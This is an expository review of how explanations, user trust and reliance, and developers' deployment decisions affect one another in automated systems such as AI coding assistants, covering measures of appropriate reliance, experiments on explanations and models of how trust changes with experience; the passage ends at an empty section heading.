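# How explanations, user trust and deployment decisions shape one another in automated systems

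## Trust, reliance and the loop that connects them to design

An automated system selects information, makes decisions or carries out actions that a person would otherwise handle. Examples include autopilots, hospital alarms and chatbots that write software. Users have to judge how far to depend on these systems, usually without fully understanding how they work. Experience can affect that judgement, and so can an explanation, meaning anything a system shows about why it gave an output, from a confidence figure to a written rationale. The companies that build the systems and the regulators who oversee them watch what users do, then change the systems, the explanations and the rules, so users have to judge again under new conditions. Researchers developed most of the vocabulary for this subject by studying autopilots and factory controllers, well before anyone applied it to present-day AI.

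A hypothetical programmer at an insurance company uses an AI coding assistant every day. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 73% of coding-assistant users do so. One morning the assistant rewrites a function that calculates premiums and adds an explanation, in the form of a note on what it changed, why, and which tests the new code passed. The programmer compares the note with the code, finds that they agree, and expects a little more of the assistant on this kind of work. That expectation is trust. Over the next month the same thing happens forty times, and the programmer begins to approve changes after reading only the note. Approving them this way is reliance. The programmer has mostly stopped checking, which means spending effort to find out whether an output is right before acting on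 it.

The assistant's developer sees only records, in which thousands of users approve nearly every change within seconds. Its product team concludes that the approval step wastes people's time, so the next version edits nine files without asking and shows one summary at the end. This changes the deployment policy, meaning the rules on where people may use a system, what it may do without approval and who must oversee it. It also changes the explanation, because the programmer now gets one paragraph instead of nine notes. Users must then decide how much to trust the assistant with less information, and their behavior again influences the next design.

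The same records could have supported the opposite decision. Quick approval might mean that the changes are good or that nobody reads them any more. A team that suspected inattention would have kept the approval step and perhaps added a warning. A good outcome depends largely on whether anyone in the cycle can tell which explanation is right.

### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most later work takes its definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Earlier authors had used the word for a belief, an intention or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See arranged these in a sequence. People form beliefs about a system from what they have seen and heard of it. Those beliefs influence their trust,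 which contributes to an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or letting it act.

The distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, an act, matters because many other factors affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to set it up. Operators also tend to stay with manual control when they are confident in themselves and doubt the machine, and to hand over control when they doubt themselves. People can even rely on advice with little trust in its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

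Programmers' trust in the accuracy of AI tools has fallen even as adoption has grown. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the share who used the tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84% in the 2025 survey, while more respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). But adoption is a crude measure of reliance, because someone can use a tool more and also check its output more.

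Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) offered respondents different answers, so its figures do not continue that series, but they indicate what trust depends on. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 7% extended their trust to important work decisions, and 12% did not trust AI output for most work tasks. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether the 48% actually check the output.

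### Too much and too little

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) insist on separating trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is an attitude of the user. Either can be high while the other is low. They add that research on explainable AI has often assumed that explanations should raise trust, although a good explanation can also show that an output should not be trusted. Lee and See had already advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

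A single overall level of trust can be correct on average and still lead people to make mistakes. Suppose the programmer's assistant is excellent at writing tests and poor at restructuring databases. Someone who trusts it moderately at everything will waste time checking good tests and let bad database changes through. That person's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole system. They also want trust to have resolution, so that large differences in what a system can do produce large differences in trust.

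The behavioural counterparts are overreliance, accepting wrong output, and underreliance, rejecting output that would have helped. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lee and See illustrate overreliance with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For underreliance, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

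In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly on 1% of normal readings, and one reading in a thousand reflects a real fault. In 100,000 readings, the alarm will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times in eleven, but will miss the 99 real faults it detects.

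Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so some causes of poor reliance lie in decisions made long before the operator uses the system.

### A two-part measure

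To find out whether reliance is appropriate, a researcher has to know what the person would have done without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. Two ratios come out of this:

- Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person began wrong, received correct advice and switched to it) ÷ (all cases in which the person began wrong and received correct advice).
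- Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person began right, received wrong advice and kept the original answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person began right and received wrong advice).

Both run from 0 to 1. A low value of relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and a low value of relative self-reliance indicates overreliance.

In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben each judge whether 200 code changes contain a fault, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's verdict. Alone, each is right 130 times, and the assistant is right 160 times. Neither changes an answer that the assistant agrees with.

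| First answer | Advice | Cases | Ana follows advice | Ben follows advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 200 | 160 | 160 |

Ana relies on the assistant more appropriately than Ben does, although both accept 80% of its advice. Because the assistant is right 80% of the time, that figure alone makes both look perfectly calibrated. Ana's relative AI reliance is 75% (45/60) and her relative self-reliance is 83% (25/30), compared with 50% (30/60) and 33% (10/30) for Ben. Ana finishes with 170 correct answers (85%), more than she or the assistant would manage alone. Ben finishes with 140 (70%) and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

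Simpler tests miss this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, a 2026 study of decision support in industry, lists three signs of excessive reliance. One is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, which neither Ana nor Ben has. Another is accepting wrong advice more often than right advice, but Ben accepts 75% of wrong advice and 81% of right advice. He shows only the third sign, because he gives in to wrong advice when he was right (67%) more readily than he takes correct advice when he was wrong (50%).

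Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which person and system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or their own judgement. Such cases make up 110 of the 160 acceptances in the example, which is why the plain acceptance rate is so uninformative. But the exclusion also removes the ten occasions on which Ana and the assistant made the same mistake and she let it stand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the newer approach, and ten used an older one that counts every accepted error as overreliance.

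In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who got advice without explanations switched to correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in about 72%. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, so a good deal of resistance was reasonable, even though these rates look like heavy underreliance.

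Researchers also disagree about what "appropriate" reliance should mean. If automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, some researchers would call it appropriate to always follow the automation, even when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues accept this when errors are random and a person could not detect them. When errors follow a pattern, they argue, people can learn to judge case by case, so the person and system together should outperform either alone. Ana meets that higher standard. The case-by-case definition is still more useful for finding where things go wrong, but not every accepted error is a lapse, because a sensible policy of following the automation will let some errors through.

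The measure's main limitation is practical, because it requires a first answer from the user and a known correct answer. The programmer at the insurance company supplies neither, since the point of the assistant is to avoid writing the code twice. The developer therefore has only the acceptance rate.

### Two loops at different speeds

The error in trust is the gap between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. Feedback is amplifying when a pass through the loop widens that gap and correcting when it narrows it. Rising trust can be either, and it is correcting in someone who began too sceptical.

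Lee and See describe both reinforcement and correction of trust in what can be called the user-level loop, the fast cycle in which one person's trust, use and experience of a system affect one another. People do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. People who trust a system highly watch it less, so their trust may keep growing even when faults occur. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to full automation and another to full manual control. Faults that people notice correct their trust, which drops over time after a failure and recovers gradually once the system works again.

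Which kind prevails depends heavily on what the user can see. An operator can observe an automatic pump controller only while it is running the pump, so someone who has switched to manual control may never learn that the controller has improved. It also depends on the user's other duties. Lee and See report that people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, whereas people with other duties did much worse, and experienced pilots showed the same pattern. In a flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved detection afterwards. Checking takes effort, so watching a reliable system less closely is not necessarily careless. The programmer who stopped reading the code after forty accurate notes may have struck a reasonable balance for that version of the assistant.

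In the developer-level loop, however, users' behaviour leads developers or regulators to change the system or its rules. Lee and See's model treats the automation and its display as given, so it does not cover this loop. Parasuraman and Riley's notion of abuse covers only the half in which design decisions affect users.

The loops run at very different speeds. One bad answer can change a user's mind in seconds, while a new release typically takes weeks or months and a new regulation takes years. Users therefore bring habits from the old version to each new one. After forty accurate notes about single edits, the programmer will probably also trust a summary of nine edits, even though the notes are weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

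Developers also act on pooled figures. If the assistant's maker removed the approval step and let every verdict stand, Ben's accuracy would rise from 70% to 80% and Ana's would fall from 85% to 80%. The average would rise from 77.5% to 80%, but Ana, who was catching errors, could no longer do so. Acceptance would then be 100% because users could not reject a verdict, and a team that took this for satisfaction would have built an amplifying loop. Auditing a random sample of approved changes would create a correcting loop, because it adds evidence that doesn't depend on users' trust.

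Experiments rarely follow the cycle this far. Most measure a single link, such as the effect of an explanation on trust, or of trust on reliance. The 2026 paper *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* says the decision-support literature mainly concerns how users form trust and how trust affects reliance. Work on repeated use is growing, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites studies of legal decisions and of chess players who used AI feedback over time. But according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews find no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. An experiment that holds the system fixed also cannot show how a developer responds to its users. Participants differ from daily users too. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices, mostly lay people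 or crowd workers, who had not formed habits over months of use.

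## What explanations do to trust and reliance

The note with each of the coding assistant's changes can influence the programmer in several ways at once. It lists tests that the programmer can rerun, so part of it is evidence. Its fluent, orderly wording may suggest competence even to someone who barely takes in the content. It may also disclose a limit, such as a function that no test covers. Because the note takes time to read, a busy programmer may skip it, or read it instead of the code.

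Much of the research began from the hope that explanations would give users evidence about whether to trust an answer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). On this view, someone who reads a faulty explanation will grow suspicious of the answer, so explanations should raise trust in correct answers and lower it in wrong ones. Sceptics think that few people read so closely, and that explanations mostly raise trust whether or not the answer deserves it. Both sides expect explanations to increase reliance on correct answers, but sceptics expect them to increase reliance on wrong answers too.

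### Small averages and mixed results

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies, mostly of AI systems that do not generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. Results varied across the studies far more than chance would produce. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the correlation does not show whether the trust was deserved.

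*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of how often people decided correctly. People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw the answers alone by only 0.09. If accuracy across individuals has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, as it did in one experiment on beer reviews, 0.09 standard deviations is less than half a point. The gain was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag included explanations that highlight the inputs that influenced the answer, show similar examples, or describe what change would have altered the answer. This mostly excludes written rationales from language models.

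Experiments disagree on whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Three showed a benefit, three showed harm and four showed no effect. One format, highlighting the features that mattered most in a particular case, produced all three outcomes. They suspected that explanations add information but also change people's trust in the AI and their confidence in themselves, so they ran an experiment with 200 people to examine whether explanations affect reliance through either of these changes.

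### More agreement, right or wrong

Explanations can have an average effect near zero on people's accuracy because they raise it when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They asked crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. They chose items on which the AI was roughly as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT), so that people would gain little by always deferring to it.

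On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words behind the answer. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

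The way Bansal and colleagues made the explanations helps account for this. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer option, matching the tone and length of the argument for the correct one, so the arguments for wrong answers looked as good as those for right ones. In the beer reviews, a highlighted sentence could be favourable even though the review ended negatively, and a reader might stop at the highlight. In a pilot study, also highlighting the evidence for the runner-up answer seemed to reduce reliance on wrong advice, but it didn't improve overall accuracy.

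Experiments with language models have produced similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used predictions drawn from census and student records. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than when they saw only the prediction, but their accuracy did not change. The effect on how often they followed the AI weakened when the wording became extreme. In a tutoring task, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased overreliance (p = .004), while highlighting parts of the text had no measurable effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

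Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered alone, then could revise after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation was therefore followed by higher confidence without higher accuracy, though the sample was small.

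Explanations may raise trust by making users feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model's explanations of technical charts raised users' ratings of both their understanding and their trust. The rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for 0.239 of the 0.255-point rise in trust. Both figures come from self-ratings, so they don't measure whether users actually understood the charts.

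Even appropriate reliance can improve solely because people agree with the AI more often. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared giving people one overall piece of AI advice with also giving them separate advice for each type of input, along with written explanations. The additions raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the AI more often. They did not get better at distinguishing correct advice from flawed advice.

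If an explanation makes people follow all of an AI's advice more often, whether right or wrong, it can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on how accurate an AI the researcher chose. Suppose a share *a* of the advice is right, and the explanation makes people follow all advice *x* percentage points more often. The share of appropriate decisions (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice) rises by *a* × *x* because people follow more right advice, and falls by (1 − *a*) × *x* because they also follow more wrong advice. The net change is *x* × (2*a* − 1). If people follow advice ten points more often, the share rises by six points with an AI that is right 80% of the time, stays the same with one that is right half the time, and falls by two points with one that is right 40% of the time.

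### The price of checking

People may still be able to use explanations as evidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit of doing so. They point out that in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to check.

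In a simplified model, checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *B* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would expose the error and lead to the right answer, *B* is the value of a right answer, and *c* is the time and effort checking takes. An explanation can help by lowering *c* or raising *d*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

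The highlighted path did not change overreliance in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It clearly reduced overreliance in the large mazes, where scanning a coloured line for a wall is less tedious than tracing a route unaided. The researchers also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlights did, and about as much as no explanation, because people had to map the words onto the maze step by step.

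In the fourth study, people also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI errs in one maze out of five and a check always catches the error, checking is worth an average of ten cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower.

In the most extreme version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. The result shows that people will reject an answer once they know it is wrong, but it is of little use to designers, because software that can mark its own illegal move could have avoided making it. The mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations in general, because every wrong answer contains a flaw that anyone can see, so *d* is close to one for anyone who looks.

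In these studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues also limited one of the effects that sceptics worry about by deliberately removing features that tend to raise trust. They gave no accuracy figures, avoided humanlike language and told people nothing about their results during the main task. Outside such an experiment, an explanation that makes checking easier may also convince the user that checking is unnecessary, which lowers *p* in the formula. Both views of explanations can therefore be right about the same display. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, a check catches 80% of errors, and the user thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking is then worth 16 points. If it takes effort equivalent to 20 points, the user skips it, and an explanation that halves the effort to 10 points makes it worthwhile. But if the same explanation persuades the user that the AI errs only 10% of the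 time, checking is worth 8 points and the user skips it again.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning does not do this by itself. Fok and Weld also think that, for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy. If so, the maze results are an exception, and designers should expect little from explanations in most other tasks.

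### Written reasons and confidence figures

A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how much results can depend on the task. A hundred students, twenty in each condition, worked on ten of the visual puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four. Students recovered from an error if they rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the correct one. Those who saw written explanations from a language model recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while those who saw the AI's probability for each answer option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%).

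A test across the four AI-supported conditions did not reach significance (p = .055), and the paper treats the gap as descriptive, although it looks large. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions either. The comparison is also weaker because the students were catching the errors of two different systems. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, while the probabilities came with answers from a small network trained on these puzzles. Students without any AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who rightly doubted the AI could not have found the correct answer themselves.

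The ranking changed in a third experiment, in which 80 students answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again wrong on four questions out of ten.

| Display | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
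| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's own explanations agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Following the AI more often could not by itself produce both effects. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60%. Among the studies of written explanations covered here, this result gives the calibrating view its strongest support. The group was more accurate than students shown any of the other displays. The finding about correcting wrong answers is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

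Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than spatial ones, just as written directions served people poorly in the mazes. The quality of the probabilities may also matter. On the visual puzzles, the network often spread its probability over several options, which was a useful sign of uncertainty, but on the LSAT the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Because the two experiments differ in task, model, explanations and probabilities, they cannot show which of these caused the different results.

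### Evidence within reach

An explanation can also direct people to evidence independent of the AI. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. All participants saw a verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or asked for more research.

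Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. They seem to have judged the verdicts mainly by the evidence. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% among those without written reasons and 55–57% among those with them, so the explanations partly replaced reading the evidence, without a measurable increase in mistakes. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less (r = −0.29), although the correlation doesn't show which came first.

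The conditions favoured checking: the documents were one click away, the instructions described them as reliable, and people had up to five minutes per claim. Anyone who doubted a verdict only had to ask for more research, not find the right answer. Far fewer people look at evidence when it sits behind web links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10–28% clicked. In one of these, overreliance was lower when answers listed sources, even though most people never opened them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also describes research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources had a more balanced effect. Sources that nobody opens cannot serve as evidence, but they may serve as a sign of credibility. In the study with few clicks, the researchers had vetted the sources for quality, but users might give the same benefit of the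 doubt to a system that cited poor ones.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then made a final decision. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues in the question. This gives some support to offering checkable evidence, because a player can compare a cited clue with the question in seconds. But the study did not assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

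Gor and colleagues also found that players trusted agents based on surface similarity and the presence of quotations, although coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were what predicted that an agent was right. Agreement also misled teams, which failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time when one agent repeated their own wrong answer.

### Telling people where a system fails

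Disclosing an AI's limits ought to be the most direct way to prevent too much trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK; medical training was not required. Participants judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the model. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw examples of unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result for the same lesion.

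The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases they saw. Only the disclosure about altered photographs had a reliable effect, and only on ratings of individual cases, not of the system as a whole. The set of 15 cases a person received explained much more of the variation than anything in the introduction. Participants also found it hard to keep trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart when rating a case, so the three scales may not have measured different things. The study did not measure reliance.

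A confidence figure shows a system's limits case by case and takes almost no time to read, but it helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues corrected their classifier's figures before showing them, and people did well with them. In the trivia tournaments, choosing the more confident side when humans and AI disagreed was hardly better than chance. Warren and colleagues balanced their eight claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct than low-certainty ones. Participants had no way to discover this, and they used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

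### Does ease of checking explain the mixed results?

Whether an explanation helps depends in large part on how easily people can use it to check the answer. If so, a highlighted path should help in a large maze and written directions should not. This also fits the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose arguments for LSAT answers took effort to assess and looked equally good for right and wrong answers. In studies of predictions from census and student records, readers had nothing to check the answer against, and explanations led them to follow the system more often without making them more accurate. When evidence was a click away, the type of explanation made little difference.

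Other results fit less well. Highlighted words are quick to look at, yet studies of highlighting have found benefit, harm and no effect. The account needs *d* because a quick look doesn't help if it doesn't expose the error. The two LSAT experiments are harder to reconcile. Both used verbal explanations for verbal problems, and Cohen and colleagues reused the earlier expert explanations, but only the ones from ChatGPT-5 produced a large gain. An untested possibility is that a model's reasoning for a wrong answer contains a gap that a careful reader can spot, whereas a person who sets out to defend a wrong answer hides it.

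The experiments may also conflict less than they appear to. When Haag removed five extreme estimates, the share of variation between results that was not due to chance fell from 50% to 15%. Differences in AI accuracy can produce further contradictions, as the arithmetic of following the AI's advice shows.

The larger problem is that the argument becomes circular if an explanation is called checkable only after it has helped. A fair test would first measure how long people take to find a planted error with each explanation and how often they succeed, then use those results to predict reliance in a new group. The fifth study by Vasconcelos and colleagues comes closest. It asked 76 people to put a monetary value on different explanations, and they valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read. But this study, too, used only mazes. For now,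 ease of checking is the best single account of the mixed results. It has strong support in one artificial task and plausibly fits the results from others.

If people cannot easily check most of the answers they receive, someone else may have to. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that domain experts verify systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on explanations that a second model constructs afterwards. They argue that a second model that reproduced everything the first one does would make the first one transparent, so any explanation of an opaque system must be unfaithful to some degree, or its faithfulness is unknown.

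An unfaithful explanation does the most damage when users can't check the answer themselves. If an AI solves a maze, the user can check that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, however the AI found it. A patient given a melanoma score has no such test and can only ask whether the system's reasons were sound.

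## How trust changes as a user gains experience

When the coding assistant writes its first note, the programmer has little to judge it by except the note itself. By the fortieth note, the programmer also knows how some of the earlier changes turned out. Most experiments on explanations end before users gain this kind of experience, and a questionnaire at the end of a session can miss how their trust changed along the way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives the example of two people who have equal trust at one moment but reached it by different paths.

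### A running estimate

In the simplest model, trust is the user's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the next output will be right. The user revises it after every outcome:

new trust = old trust + α × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a programmer whose trust is 0.70 moves to 0.73 after a success and to 0.63 after a failure. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the programmer sees every outcome, trust eventually fluctuates around 0.80, regardless of where it started.

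The failure lowers trust more than the success raises it, even though the formula treats them alike, because 0.70 is further from 0 than from 1. When trust is 0.95, one failure lowers it by almost 0.10, and it takes about ten successes to return to 0.95. A steep fall in trust after a trusted system fails is therefore not, on its own, evidence of prejudice against machines.

A fixed learning rate gives the latest outcome the same weight however long the user has known the system. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, each new outcome counts for less as the record grows. Suppose the programmer's initial trust of 0.70 is worth ten past outcomes, seven of them good. One failure lowers it to 7/11, or 0.64. If the programmer had first seen 90 more outcomes in the same proportion, the failure would lower trust only from 0.70 to 70/101, or about 0.693. This is sensible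 while the system stays the same, but after a new release it can make the most experienced users the slowest to notice a change.

### Errors that people see

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done, and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, while others saw the results of their own forecasts, of both, or of neither.

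The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. Yet in the first study, people who had seen it perform rated their confidence in it at 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not, and they were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Across the studies, 83% of the people who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

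People lose confidence in a model after seeing it make errors, a pattern Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion. This loss of confidence was partly justified. In a study with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had not seen the model's forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, and the true figure was six. Seeing errors made this belief more accurate, but it also led people to overestimate the model's average error. The more serious mistake was in choosing whether to rely on the model. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Experiments on whether people generally prefer advice from humans or from algorithms have produced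 conflicting results.

These studies compare a machine's errors with a person's. To compare a machine's errors with its own successes, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people reported their trust after each of 100 trials. In Guo and Yang's model, each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to a running total in the system's favour, each failure adds a weight *w*_f to a total against it, and trust is the favourable share. For a system with reliability *r*, trust eventually settles at

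*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

In Guo and Yang's model, the level at which a user's trust settles equals the system's true reliability only if successes and failures carry equal weight, and for most participants failures weighed more. With illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.62. Someone can therefore see every outcome, keep learning indefinitely and still trust the system too little.

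The model predicted most participants' trust well, but some people's trust swung widely, and four reported almost none throughout. Guo and Yang call these three groups Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The grouping partly reflects the method, because one of its two criteria was how well the model fitted each person. With a new trust report every ten trials, the model's average prediction error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. With a report only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

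### Trust that lags behind the evidence

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. After a fault, operators' trust changed over several trials instead of all at once. The papers Lee wrote with his supervisor, Neville Moray, in this period are the usual source for the idea that trust has inertia. Trust also helped explain how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use.

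Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, represent inertia by separating what an operator believes about a system from how much the operator trusts it. When operators can observe the system's performance, their belief moves towards its true capability, at a rate set by the transparency of the interface. When they cannot, belief drifts back towards its starting point. Trust then follows belief (leaving out random variation):

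new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × belief

Suppose a serious fault lowers belief from 0.90 to 0.60, and *s* is 0.2. If trust also began at 0.90, it is still 0.84 after one trial and 0.75 after three. A clearer display would speed up the change in belief, but trust would still lag. The model overstates the benefit of explanations, because it only lets information move belief towards the truth and leaves out fluent explanations of wrong answers.

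### Beliefs that stay where they were

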